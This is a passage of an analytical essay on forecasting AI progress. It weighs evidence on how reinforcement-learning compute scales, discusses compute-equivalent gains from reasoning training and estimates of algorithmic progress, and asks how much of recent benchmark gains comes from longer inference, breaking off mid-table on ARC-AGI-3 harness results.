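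It is easy to see from their fitted values how little the first 200 steps reveal about later ones. For the mathematics-only model on the 2024 AIME, which started at 14.3%, the two formulas give these scores:

| RL steps | Sigmoid | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (end of the fit) | 34% | 34% |
| 350 (end of the test) | 36% | 38% |
| 2,000 | 38% | 52% |
| 20,000 | 38% | 70% |

The last two rows are extrapolations. With 100 times the training, the formulas differ by 32 points, although they gave almost the same value at the point where the fit ended.

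The estimated ceilings can be just as fragile, because a run that hasn't levelled off contains little information about where it will. For the model with coding practice, the same scores on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench gave a sigmoid ceiling of 48.5% when the team measured compute in GPU-hours and 38% when they measured it in training steps.

Cheng and colleagues also explain theoretically why both formulas fit. In their model, RL shifts probability towards solution strategies that work. Under strong simplifying assumptions, including a single training problem, they prove that either curve stays close to the true curve as long as the probability of choosing a working strategy changes only modestly. The maximum error grows with the square of that change, so the proof supports only short extrapolations.

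Forecasts of AI progress often span several orders of magnitude, but this test covered only a doubling of RL compute, or 0.3 of an order of magnitude. A forecast for 1,000 times more RL compute extends ten times as far on a logarithmic scale. It also depends on developers keeping the same model, tasks and method throughout, which they almost certainly won't.

### Ord's reading of the OpenAI charts

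In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord tried to measure returns over a longer range using the two charts in the o1 announcement, which plot AIME accuracy against compute. He read both horizontal axes as covering a factor of 100. His revised version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), includes a copy of the charts with relative compute marked on the axes, which confirms this reading.

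In the inference chart, 100 times more compute raises accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while in the RL chart the same increase raises it from about 33% to 66%. Ord judged the RL slope to be almost exactly half the inference slope. Because the compute axis is logarithmic, half the slope means that the compute multiplier needed for the same gain is squared, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute, compared with 100 times more inference compute.

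He checked this against a later OpenAI chart that follows o1 and its successor o3 through RL training. Accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increases 10,000-fold. Based on the rounded percentages, a 60-point gain takes about 4,000 times more RL compute on a straight line through the o1 figures and about 7,000 times more on one through the o3 figures, rather than exactly 10,000, so the charts only support an estimate of "several thousand".

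As a second check, Ord compared finished models. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute to train o3 as o1, and o3 matched o1's performance with about a third of the tokens. This fits the squaring rule, since the square root of ten is about 3.2. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but that comparison adds little evidence because Ord had no published figure for GPT-5's RL compute and noted only that another tenfold increase would fit the pattern.

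Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Ord cites two estimates, one by Jones in 2021 and one by Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI in 2023, that a 100-fold increase in training compute gives about the same gain as a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. Getting that gain from RL would take the square of 1,000, or a million times more RL compute. He concluded that RL had been cheap only because it started from a very small base, and that another million-fold increase would be unaffordable.

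### The objections

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts part of this argument. It agrees that extra inference often seems more efficient than extra RL for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer, and that RL makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to use longer outputs productively.

Its main objection is that there is little RL data. The slopes come from a few points on charts with the compute figures removed, and curves like these often depend on details that outsiders can't see. The labelled copy of the o1 charts partly resolves the problem with the axes, since relative compute is enough to compare slopes, but it adds no data points or benchmarks.

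Epoch AI also argues that better methods can steepen the curve. In a comparison by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, although at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. If the slope of the o1 chart doubled, Ord's 10,000-fold requirement would fall to 100-fold, the same as for inference. OpenAI had little reason to optimise RL in 2024, when it was a small part of training costs.

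The reply's other argument is that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls quickly. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that it falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. To get about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. This is a good reason to think that inference costs won't stay high for any particular task. It doesn't affect the comparison between RL and inference slopes, because those slopes describe how much capability improves with more compute at a given time.

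Another objection, from readers who discussed the essay online, was that extra inference can't always replace RL. They argued that a model without reasoning training stops improving after a while, however long it thinks, and that RL raises the level at which this happens. If so, no single ratio between RL and inference compute holds everywhere, and the ratio from the o1 charts applies only where more of either still improves performance.

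Ord had linked the shallow slope to the small amount of information that RL extracts from each operation, less than a ten-thousandth of what pretraining gets. Another objection was that a constant 10,000-fold inefficiency would move the whole curve to the right without changing its slope. To explain the shallow slope, the inefficiency would have to grow during training.

Longer answers could reduce the returns to reinforcement-learning compute. Suppose answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, roughly as it did for R1-Zero. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. If accuracy depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, longer answers alone halve the slope of accuracy against the logarithm of compute. Developers could partly avoid this by controlling answer length or spending more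 on new practice tasks.

The critic who made the point about slope still expected RL to scale worse than pretraining, but by less than Ord estimated. He guessed that matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute, while Ord estimated a million times more.

### What survives

Ord's finding that RL compute is less efficient than inference compute holds up reasonably well, and his critics mostly accept it. On AIME, for OpenAI's first two generations of reasoning models, a tenfold increase in RL compute raised scores by about half as many points as a tenfold increase in inference compute. The 10,000-fold figure deserves much less confidence because it depends exponentially on the slope, so a modest error in the slope produces a huge error in the figure.

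The million-fold figure is even weaker. It comes from squaring an exchange rate between training and inference that was already uncertain. Jones estimated that rate from AlphaZero agents, which learn board games by playing against themselves. Their training was a form of RL, so it is an odd basis for estimating the value of pretraining a language model.

Ord's line and the sigmoid can both be right, even though AIME accuracy kept rising over a 10,000-fold increase in compute while the runs of Khatri and colleagues levelled off much sooner. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model, the practice tasks or the method between o1 and o3, and any of these changes could have raised the ceiling. A line drawn through successive models would then combine the returns to RL compute with the gains from any other improvements.

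### Can RL and pretraining compute go into one total?

Adding RL FLOPs to pretraining FLOPs works for estimating cost or the number of chips. The sum is not a sound basis for predicting capability, because the predictions can be too high or too low.

Adding RL compute to pretraining compute and applying the older relationship between compute and capability can give far too low a forecast, as it does for R1-Zero. According to Khatri and colleagues, the model's RL used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. With the older relationship's slope k of 0.168, that increase predicts a gain of about 0.006 units, or about four days of progress at the frontier. Yet the model's AIME score rose fivefold. A broad index would show a smaller jump than a single mathematics exam, but plainly more than four days of progress.

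The error changes sign late in a long run. In the worked example, the first 50,000 GPU-hours raise the score from 30% to 62% and the second 50,000 add less than two points, but a single compute total counts both halves equally.

Multiplying RL compute by a fixed conversion factor before adding it to pretraining compute wouldn't solve this, because the factor would have to change during the run and would depend on the pretrained model. Llama 4 Scout passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of its RL compute, so RL compute was more effective on the larger model.

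As with the chess models, total compute could still predict capability if every developer split it optimally between pretraining and RL. Forecasters can't check how close developers are to that split, because most leading ones don't publish how much compute they use for RL.

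## What is reasoning training worth in pretraining compute?

The amount of compute used for RL is a poor guide to its value, so forecasters can instead estimate how many times more pretraining compute an ordinary model would have needed to match the reasoning model's score. This multiple is the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of reasoning training, and the best-known estimate is about ten. That estimate is a fair order of magnitude for a few tests and the first year of reasoning models, but it is much less reliable as a fixed multiplier in a forecast.

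### How the conversion works

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI made this estimate in August 2025. Their calculation goes:

1. Collect the pretraining compute and the test scores of several models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT models.
2. Fit a sigmoid that turns compute into an expected score.
3. Read the curve backwards from the reasoning model's score to the pretraining compute that an ordinary model would need for the same score.
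4. Divide the result by the compute of the base model, the one that the developer turned into the reasoning model.

The sigmoid becomes a straight line if the score p is written as a logit, ln(p/(1 − p)):

logit(p) = a + s × log₁₀ C

C is pretraining compute, a is a constant and s is the gain in logits from ten times the compute. If the base model lies on the curve, a cancels out and

CEG = 10^((logit of reasoning score − logit of base score) / s)

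Suppose that the base model scores 50%. This is close to the 49% that Epoch AI measured for two versions of GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. Suppose also that s is 1.15, a value chosen only for illustration. The formula then gives:

| Reasoning model's score | CEG | CEG if the score were one point higher |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 9 | 10 |
| 90% | 81 | 103 |
| 97% | 1,050 | 2,400 |

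With this slope, the CEG is roughly the square of the ratio between the two models' odds of a correct answer. The odds are 1 to 1 at 50%, 3 to 1 at 75% and 32 to 1 at 97%, so the CEG rises steeply as the score nears 100%. One extra percentage point barely changes the CEG in the top row but more than doubles it in the bottom row.

Errors in the slope grow in the same way. If s could be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.3, a score of 75% gives a CEG between 7 and 13, while 97% gives one between about 470 and 3,000. Mistakes in the test also distort the CEG. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, which the formula converts to a CEG of 363, however good the model is.

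### The estimates for o1 and Claude

On GPQA Diamond, Ho and Berg found a CEG of about 9 for o1-high (o1 set to high thinking effort) relative to GPT-4o. They repeated the calculation for other OpenAI reasoning models and for two mathematics tests, OTIS Mock AIME and MATH Level 5. They could not use most other developers' models because Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few data points for a good curve, Llama had no clear reasoning model, and Gemini had no compute estimates.

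Claude was a partial exception. Because Anthropic had described Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking switched off, as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Ho and Berg treated the newer model as the older one plus reasoning training. Claude's CEGs ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10, broadly similar to those for OpenAI's models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a budget of 64,000 thinking tokens, the CEG was four times as high on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's models had higher CEGs on Mock AIME than on MATH, while Claude had lower ones.

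Ho and Berg thought the reasoning models they compared had most likely used less than 20% more training compute than their base models. If so, that extra compute was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

The capability scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* allow a rough cross-check that depends less on the ceiling of any one test. Ho, Denain and colleagues give GPT-4o a score of 1.77 and o1-high 2.28. Dividing the 0.51 difference by their compute slope k of 0.168 and exponentiating gives a CEG of about 21. Their lowest slope would give 70 and their highest 13. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.97 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000 thinking tokens scores 2.22, which gives a CEG of only about 4. These values fall within the range from 1 to 100 but don't narrow it much.

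Ho and Berg also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking, because the same model runs with extended thinking on or off. They divided the CEG with extended thinking by the CEG without it and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Since gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each.

The "training" half of the split also includes some effect of longer answers, because even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20. In the full comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers are therefore roughly 20 to 60 times as long, and the CEG doesn't account for the extra inference compute.

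### Problems that Epoch AI acknowledged

Ho and Berg called parts of their own method "quite suspicious", partly because outsiders don't know which base model a developer used. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, in which case comparing o3 with GPT-4o also credits reasoning training with the improvements from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. A comparison using Claude 3.7 Sonnet likewise credits reasoning training with anything else Anthropic changed in that model. Comparing R1 with its base model, DeepSeek-V3, doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training either, because V3 had already learned partly from the outputs of an earlier version of R1.

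The fitted curve is biased in the other direction. Newer models in a family usually have both more compute and better algorithms, so the curve's slope includes gains that came from the algorithms. This makes the curve too steep, and the reasoning model's score converts to too little compute. In the example above, if a third of the slope came from better algorithms, the true slope would be 0.77, and a score of 75% would give a CEG of 27 instead of 9. Nobody knows whether this bias outweighs the uncertainty about base models, so the central estimate could be too high or too low.

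A large CEG, such as 1,000, also expresses a test score in terms of a training run that nobody could carry out. Ho and Berg point out that there isn't enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than that of Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. Developers could generate synthetic text, but this would probably change the scaling curve that the conversion relies on.

A CEG depends on the test as much as on the training method. If ordinary models' scores on a test level off below the reasoning model's score, no amount of pretraining can match it, so the gain has no equivalent in pretraining compute. If reasoning brings no improvement on a test, the CEG is 1. Ho and Berg found almost no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks they checked.

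### When the gain depends on scale

Ho and Berg suggested that, at least on their tests, reasoning training was plausibly a bigger advance than the Transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. Which advance is bigger depends on the amount of compute at which one compares them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the single CEG with a function f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new method needs C/f(C).

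They measured this function for the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to Transformers. They trained models of both types in a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, on the same web text. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted these power laws:

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The exponents differ, so the gap between the curves widens as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring the removable loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. Setting the two formulas equal gives a CEG that grows as C^0.28, so every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at about 77 for the compute levels of 2017.

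They then extended the curves to 2023 compute levels and estimated that the algorithmic improvements in their study gave a total gain of 3,360-fold over an LSTM. In logarithmic terms, 88% of this gain came from the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data. The gains from both changes depend on scale, and at 10^16 operations the total gain might be only about 20-fold.

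The extrapolation from such small models to 2023 levels is very large. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to almost 36,000, even though they kept the loss at 10^16 operations at its measured value. The growth of the Transformer's advantage within their experiments is much better evidence than any of the totals.

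*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar contrast. In a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined CEG of about 3.5, compared with estimates of 10 to 50 for the Transformer at large scale. However, Josephson's team ran its tests at one small scale and relied on earlier literature for the rest. Both studies measured pretraining loss and left out reasoning training.

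Scale dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the model. Relative to LSTMs, their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year. Relative to ordinary Transformers, they remain twice as efficient, with 0% annual growth, because the models get larger but their design doesn't change.

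The 0% figure assumes that mixtures of experts give a constant twofold gain, which may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites two studies that found sevenfold and twentyfold gains, both increasing with compute. But the argument about starting points doesn't depend on this example.

Forethought thinks the value of reasoning training probably grows with scale too, but knows of no work that measures its compute-equivalent gain (CEG) at different amounts of compute. RL can only reward a model for problems it sometimes solves, and very small models may solve too few. In the experiments with chess and with Qwen2.5, RL improved larger or longer-trained models faster, which also suggests that the value grows with scale. But those improvements weren't converted into pretraining compute, so they don't show how CEG changes with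 scale.

Suppose, for example, that reasoning training has a CEG of 10 at today's scale and also raises the slope k from 0.168 to 0.20. The CEG would rise to about 15 with ten times the compute and 24 with a hundred times. A forecaster who kept the multiplier at 10 would then be too low by a factor of 2.4, which is less than the existing uncertainty about the multiplier. With 100,000 times the compute, the error would reach a factor of nine.

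In the same example, reasoning methods would also seem to keep improving. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth in training compute of about 4.1 times a year. At that pace, the CEG relative to non-reasoning models would rise by about 31% a year, even if every developer kept using the same reasoning method.

### What counts as algorithmic progress?

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 2 to about 60 times a year, partly because researchers count different things. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that efficiency doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which is equivalent to 2.8 times a year. Their estimate is based on loss and excludes post-training. For the same period, Gundlach and colleagues get 2.1 times a year from the improvements they could account for.

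Ho, Denain and colleagues used capability scores instead of loss. They subtracted the contribution of training compute from each leading model's score, which left the term b in C = k·log F + b as a measure of algorithmic quality. It rose by 0.297 units a year. Dividing by k and taking the exponential gives

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year. The plausible range runs from 1 to 50, mainly because k is so uncertain. With the slope from LLaMA 2 alone the rate is 4, and with the slope from LLaMA 3.1 it is 20.

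Other choices of method changed the estimated rate about as much. It fell to 2.7 when Ho, Denain and colleagues calculated k from all the models with known compute, and rose to 20 when they used a simple regression on compute and release date. Their capability scores cover reasoning models, so the rise in b may include part of the gain from reasoning training, although the slope comes entirely from models without that training.

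The highest of these rates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The estimate covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level of a benchmark index, the paper identifies the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them, then fits a line to the fall in compute over time. The median rate across levels was 16× per year, and a weighted average was about 60×.

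The individual lines ranged from a factor of about 2 per year at one level to 30,000 at another, and most ran through eight models or fewer. In the discussion under MIRI's post, a critic suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result. When the author removed both, the weighted average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method unreliable. The author expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

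"Catch-up" in the title means reproducing a capability that some model already has. This can be easier than reaching it for the first time, because developers know it is possible and can train a small model on the outputs of a better one. A catch-up rate of 60 therefore doesn't mean effective compute at the frontier grows 60-fold each year.

The author and the critic also disagreed about reasoning training. The author considered it algorithmic progress in the same sense as the Transformer. The critic replied that training compute used to be a good proxy for the whole cost of a capability, but no longer is because reasoning models move some of that cost to inference. Each position makes sense for a different purpose. A regulator who limits the size of training runs needs to know what developers can achieve below the limit, so reasoning training should count in full. A forecast of what a capability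 will cost to use should include the extra tokens that reasoning models generate.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) puts reasoning and RL among the changes that are "not really quantifiable" as efficiency. It also estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer itself and its tuning, have added less than a factor of 10 since 2018. The paper is right that reasoning gains can't be quantified this way for scores beyond the reach of ordinary models, but converting reasoning training into pretraining compute does have a clear meaning on tests where larger ordinary models can match smaller reasoning models.

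If reasoning training counts as an algorithm, its effect on the annual rate of progress depends on the period measured. Suppose other progress is a factor of 3 a year and reasoning training contributes a one-time factor of 10. Measured over only the year in which developers adopt it, the rate would be a factor of 30 a year. Averaged over two years it would be 9.5, and over eleven years 3.7. Extending any of these rates into the future assumes that further gains of the same size keep arriving.

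Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of algorithmic progress whose ranges together run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. It warns that none of them fully captures post-training, because developers publish too little about the compute they use for it. With post-training included, it gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The article also argues that much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress may come from better training data, including text written by other models. The same problem applies to the practice tasks used to train reasoning models, since gains from better tasks would be measured as gains from a better algorithm.

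### When effective compute remains a usable unit

Effective compute can still describe reasoning models if forecasters specify the test or index, the reference model and the thinking budget for each multiplier, because changing any of these changes the result. Both models' scores should also lie on the steep part of the curve, and the equivalent pretraining run should be no larger than the data behind the curve can support.

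The multiplier also has to stay roughly constant over the range of the forecast. Checking this would require comparing reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts at widely different levels of compute, ideally with similar RL. Without such a test, it is reasonable to apply a multiplier to models with about ten times the compute, but applying it to models with 10,000 times the compute is little more than a guess.

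Forecasters usually multiply separate algorithmic gains, which can overstate the total. When Gundlach and colleagues measured improvements one at a time, the product of the gains was 21.7-fold, but all the improvements together gave a 7.9-fold gain. Reasoning training could similarly overlap with better data or fine-tuning, since these also teach models to solve problems step by step. A 10-fold gain from reasoning and a 6-fold gain from a year of other progress may combine to less than 60-fold, especially as the 6-fold rate can already include some of the reasoning gain.

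For a short forecast that starts from non-reasoning models, the safest way to use Epoch AI's estimate is to make a one-time addition to b and leave the later growth rate unchanged. A CEG of 10 then counts as ten times the training compute, or about eight months of progress at the frontier's average pace. The full range of 1 to 100 corresponds to zero to about 17 months of progress.

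## How much of the measured gain comes from thinking longer?

Outsiders have separated the effect of longer answers from the other effects of reasoning training in only one pair of models. In that pair, most of the gain came with longer answers. Developers pay for training once, but the extra tokens add to the cost of every answer. Fitting scores against training compute alone attributes the whole gain to training, so the forecast will be wrong when answers stop getting longer.

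### The missing variable

Suppose that a test score depends on training compute C and on inference compute I, measured here as the number of tokens a model writes per question:

score = a + b × log C + g × log I

With base-10 logarithms, b is the number of points gained from ten times the training compute, and g the number gained from ten times the tokens. A straight line is a fair approximation in the middle of a test's range. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate on its cybersecurity tasks.

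Now suppose a forecaster has no data on I and fits the score to log C alone. If log I rises by d for every unit of log C, then log I = c + d × log C for some constant c, and substituting gives

score = (a + g × c) + (b + g × d) × log C

The fitted slope is b + gd instead of b. Statisticians call the extra term, gd, omitted-variable bias. It is zero if longer answers don't help (g = 0) or if answer length doesn't change with training compute (d = 0). Both were roughly true of the early pretrained models, so forecasters could leave inference out without much harm.

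Suppose b is 8 points and g is 5. Training compute grows about fourfold a year, or 0.6 factors of ten. Answer length is flat until reasoning models arrive, grows tenfold a year for a while, then stops growing.

| | Before reasoning models | While answers lengthen | After answers stop lengthening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points a year from training | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Points a year from longer answers | 0 | 5 | 0 |
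| Total points a year | 4.8 | 9.8 | 4.8 |
| Fitted slope per tenfold training compute | 8 | 16.3 | 8 |

While answers are getting longer, d is 1/0.6 = 1.67, so the fitted slope is 8 + 5 × 1.67 = 16.3. The slope has doubled, although the returns to training haven't changed. A forecaster who extended this slope for three years would predict another 29 points. If answers stopped getting longer at the start of those three years, the actual gain would be 14. The points already gained from longer answers would remain, but the forecast's error would grow by 5 points each year.

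Keeping b at 8 and crediting the rest of the gain to better algorithms would make the effect of longer answers look like a roughly fourfold annual improvement in algorithms. An extra 5 points a year is the gain expected from multiplying training compute by 10^(5/8), or about 4.2.

### What happens when cost is held fixed

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in real scores and measured inference by its cost. To calculate the cost of running each benchmark, they multiplied the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's runs by the lowest price per token available at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted the logit of the score against time, first alone and then with the log of this cost as a second variable.

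These results are for models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems.

| Benchmark | Data points | Gain per year (logits) | Gain per year at fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 |

About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending, compared with about 15% on the mathematics test. The software figures are too uncertain to support much of a conclusion. The GPQA drop of 0.62 matches the bias formula. Given the cost coefficient of 0.57, it implies that the logarithm of cost rose by 1.09 a year, so cost roughly tripled each year if the logarithms are natural.

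The effect disappeared when Gundlach and colleagues looked only at the seven data points that had set records on GPQA Diamond. The gain was 1.00 a year with or without the cost variable. Seven points are very few for separating two trends, but the result is a reason not to apply the "half" to the leading models.

Cost is also an imperfect measure of inference compute. A larger model costs more per token and usually took more compute to train, so holding cost fixed also removes some of the gain from training. But tokens became cheaper over the period, so the same money bought more inference each year, and the remaining trend still includes the gain from that extra inference.

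On GPQA Diamond and the mathematics test, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's rough estimate. But the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because each new record took larger models and longer reasoning. Some runs of SWE-bench Verified now cost thousands of dollars, and OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI. Developers can't keep lengthening answers at this rate unless prices fall equally fast or customers pay more for each answer.

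### Ord's decomposition

Toby Ord made a more direct measurement in October 2025, using tokens instead of money. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same pair that Ho and Berg had used to get an even split between training and longer thinking. Ord's method also corrects for the longer answers that the newer model writes even with extended thinking off:

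1. Plot Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score against the logarithm of its output tokens at several thinking budgets, and draw a line through the points.
2. Extend the line back to the number of tokens that the older model used.
3. Count the gap between the line and the older model's score as the gain from RL at equal length.
4. Count the rest of the climb along the line as the gain from longer answers.

| Benchmark | Gain from RL at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
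|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH Level 5, the longest answers were about 30 times as long as the older model's. A 28-point gain from 30 times the tokens puts g at about 19 points per tenfold increase in tokens, nearly four times the value in the illustration above.

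The 92% figure depends partly on drawing a straight line near a score of zero, where the true relationship must bend. Ord also tried S-shaped curves, and longer answers still accounted for most of the gain. If Anthropic also improved the base model between the two releases, RL's share would be even smaller.

### Can the two gains be separated at all?

The strongest objection is that long answers are useful because of RL, so the split depends on which change is added first. Ord adds RL first, which brings 6 points on MATH Level 5, and then lengthens the answers, which brings another 28. If the answers were lengthened first, and the older model gained nothing from writing 30 times as much without RL, then longer answers would bring 0 points and RL would bring all 34. Nobody has published the older model's score at that length, but Epoch AI notes that RL lets models do tasks they couldn't do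 before with any amount of inference.

Ord accepts that RL taught the model to use longer reasoning. His 82% is best read as the share of the gain that requires extra compute for every answer. It doesn't measure how much of the gain would have occurred without RL, so it can't support the claim that RL contributed only 18%.

The g in the formula therefore depends on how much RL a model has had. A forecaster can't take g from ordinary pretrained models and apply it to reasoning models, and the g measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet may be wrong for a model with ten times the RL. Ord thought it would be more important to compare successive generations of reasoning models, but outsiders can't separate the effect of RL from the effects of other changes in each release.

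Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes counting a gain as inference scaling only when the AI's cost rises as a share of what a human would charge for the same task. A task that is twice as big takes a person about twice as long, and can be expected to take an AI about twice as many tokens. If new models use more tokens because they finish bigger tasks, that share stays the same, and this kind of progress can continue without AI becoming too expensive to use. The essay's charts illustrate the distinction with invented data, so they don't show which kind of growth has dominated.

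This objection is weak for Ord's three benchmarks because both Claude models answered the same questions, so the extra tokens didn't go to bigger tasks. It matters much more for measures such as METR's time horizon, where better models succeed on tasks that take people longer.

### Do larger models need fewer tokens?

If more training let a model solve the same problem in fewer tokens, spending on training would hold down the cost of inference. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether larger models need fewer tokens for the same problem, using five models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek had made these models by distillation, training smaller Qwen and Llama models to imitate R1.

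The problems were simple, so that the researchers could control their difficulty exactly. The models had to add a list of numbers, check whether brackets nest properly, say whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones, or find the item at a given position in a list. The problems ranged from 2 to 500 items, with 100 random examples of each size. For each model, the team fitted an exponential decline in the chance of success:

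p(n) = p_∞ + (p_0 − p_∞) × e^(−n/ν)

Here n is the number of items, p_0 is the chance of success on the smallest problems, and p_∞ is the level it approaches on very large ones. The scale ν sets how quickly success falls as n grows. A higher ν means a slower decline, and so a more capable model.

On addition, ν rose from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to about 363 for the largest. It grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.69, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.85, so doubling the parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6. The evidence is weaker on two of the other tasks. For brackets and for zeros and ones, the version of the formula that better predicted held-out results gave exponents of only 0.07 and 0.25 at the recommended sampling setting, and both intervals include zero.

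Laber and colleagues then measured the length of correct answers. Larger problems took more tokens, but larger models didn't write systematically shorter answers to problems of the same size. In the list-lookup task, answer length scaled as model size to the power −0.03, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.25. That interval is consistent with anything from a 70% cut in length to a 2.6-fold increase between the smallest and largest models, so the study can't rule out a large saving.

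The comparison has other weak points. The four smaller models came from Qwen and the largest from Llama, and the two families split text into tokens differently. Developers also rarely reward models for brevity, so a lack of savings may reflect current training more than what large models could do.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) did find a saving in a broader comparison, which grouped models by training compute and averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, one group needed 1.6 million tokens, while the group with ten times the training compute needed 111,300, about a fourteenth as many. Ruiloba Portilla says that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference,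 although a 14-fold difference is closer to 1.2.

Both results can be true. The saving appears among the best models from many developers, and the models with more training compute may also have had better data and methods. Laber and colleagues compared models that had all learned from the same teacher, and counted tokens only for correct answers.

The exchange rate also allows a rough check of the illustration. If b is 1.2 to 1.4 times g, answers that get ten times longer each year would make the fitted slope 2.2 to 2.4 times the true one, slightly more than the doubling in the example. This assumes that g is constant, but the curves in Ruiloba Portilla's data flattened at high token counts in every half-year period. The gain per token also varied by model and task. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day. The larger model used nine times the training compute and gained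 about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a scientific programming test, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests customer-service tasks.

### One model, many scores

A model can fail tasks on a small token budget that it could solve on a larger one. About 8% of the narrow cybersecurity tasks that AISI used went unsolved by every model until the budget reached at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million. On public software engineering tests, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

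The measured rate of progress also depends on the token budget, even when every model gets the same one. According to the news site The Decoder, AISI found that the length of cybersecurity tasks leading models can do doubled every 40 to 50 days with a budget of 50 million tokens, compared with every 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million. The rates differed because newer models gained more from the larger budget.

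The software around a model can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out by playing. A program called a harness shows the model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports results for OpenAI's leading model on two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model keep only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

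| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
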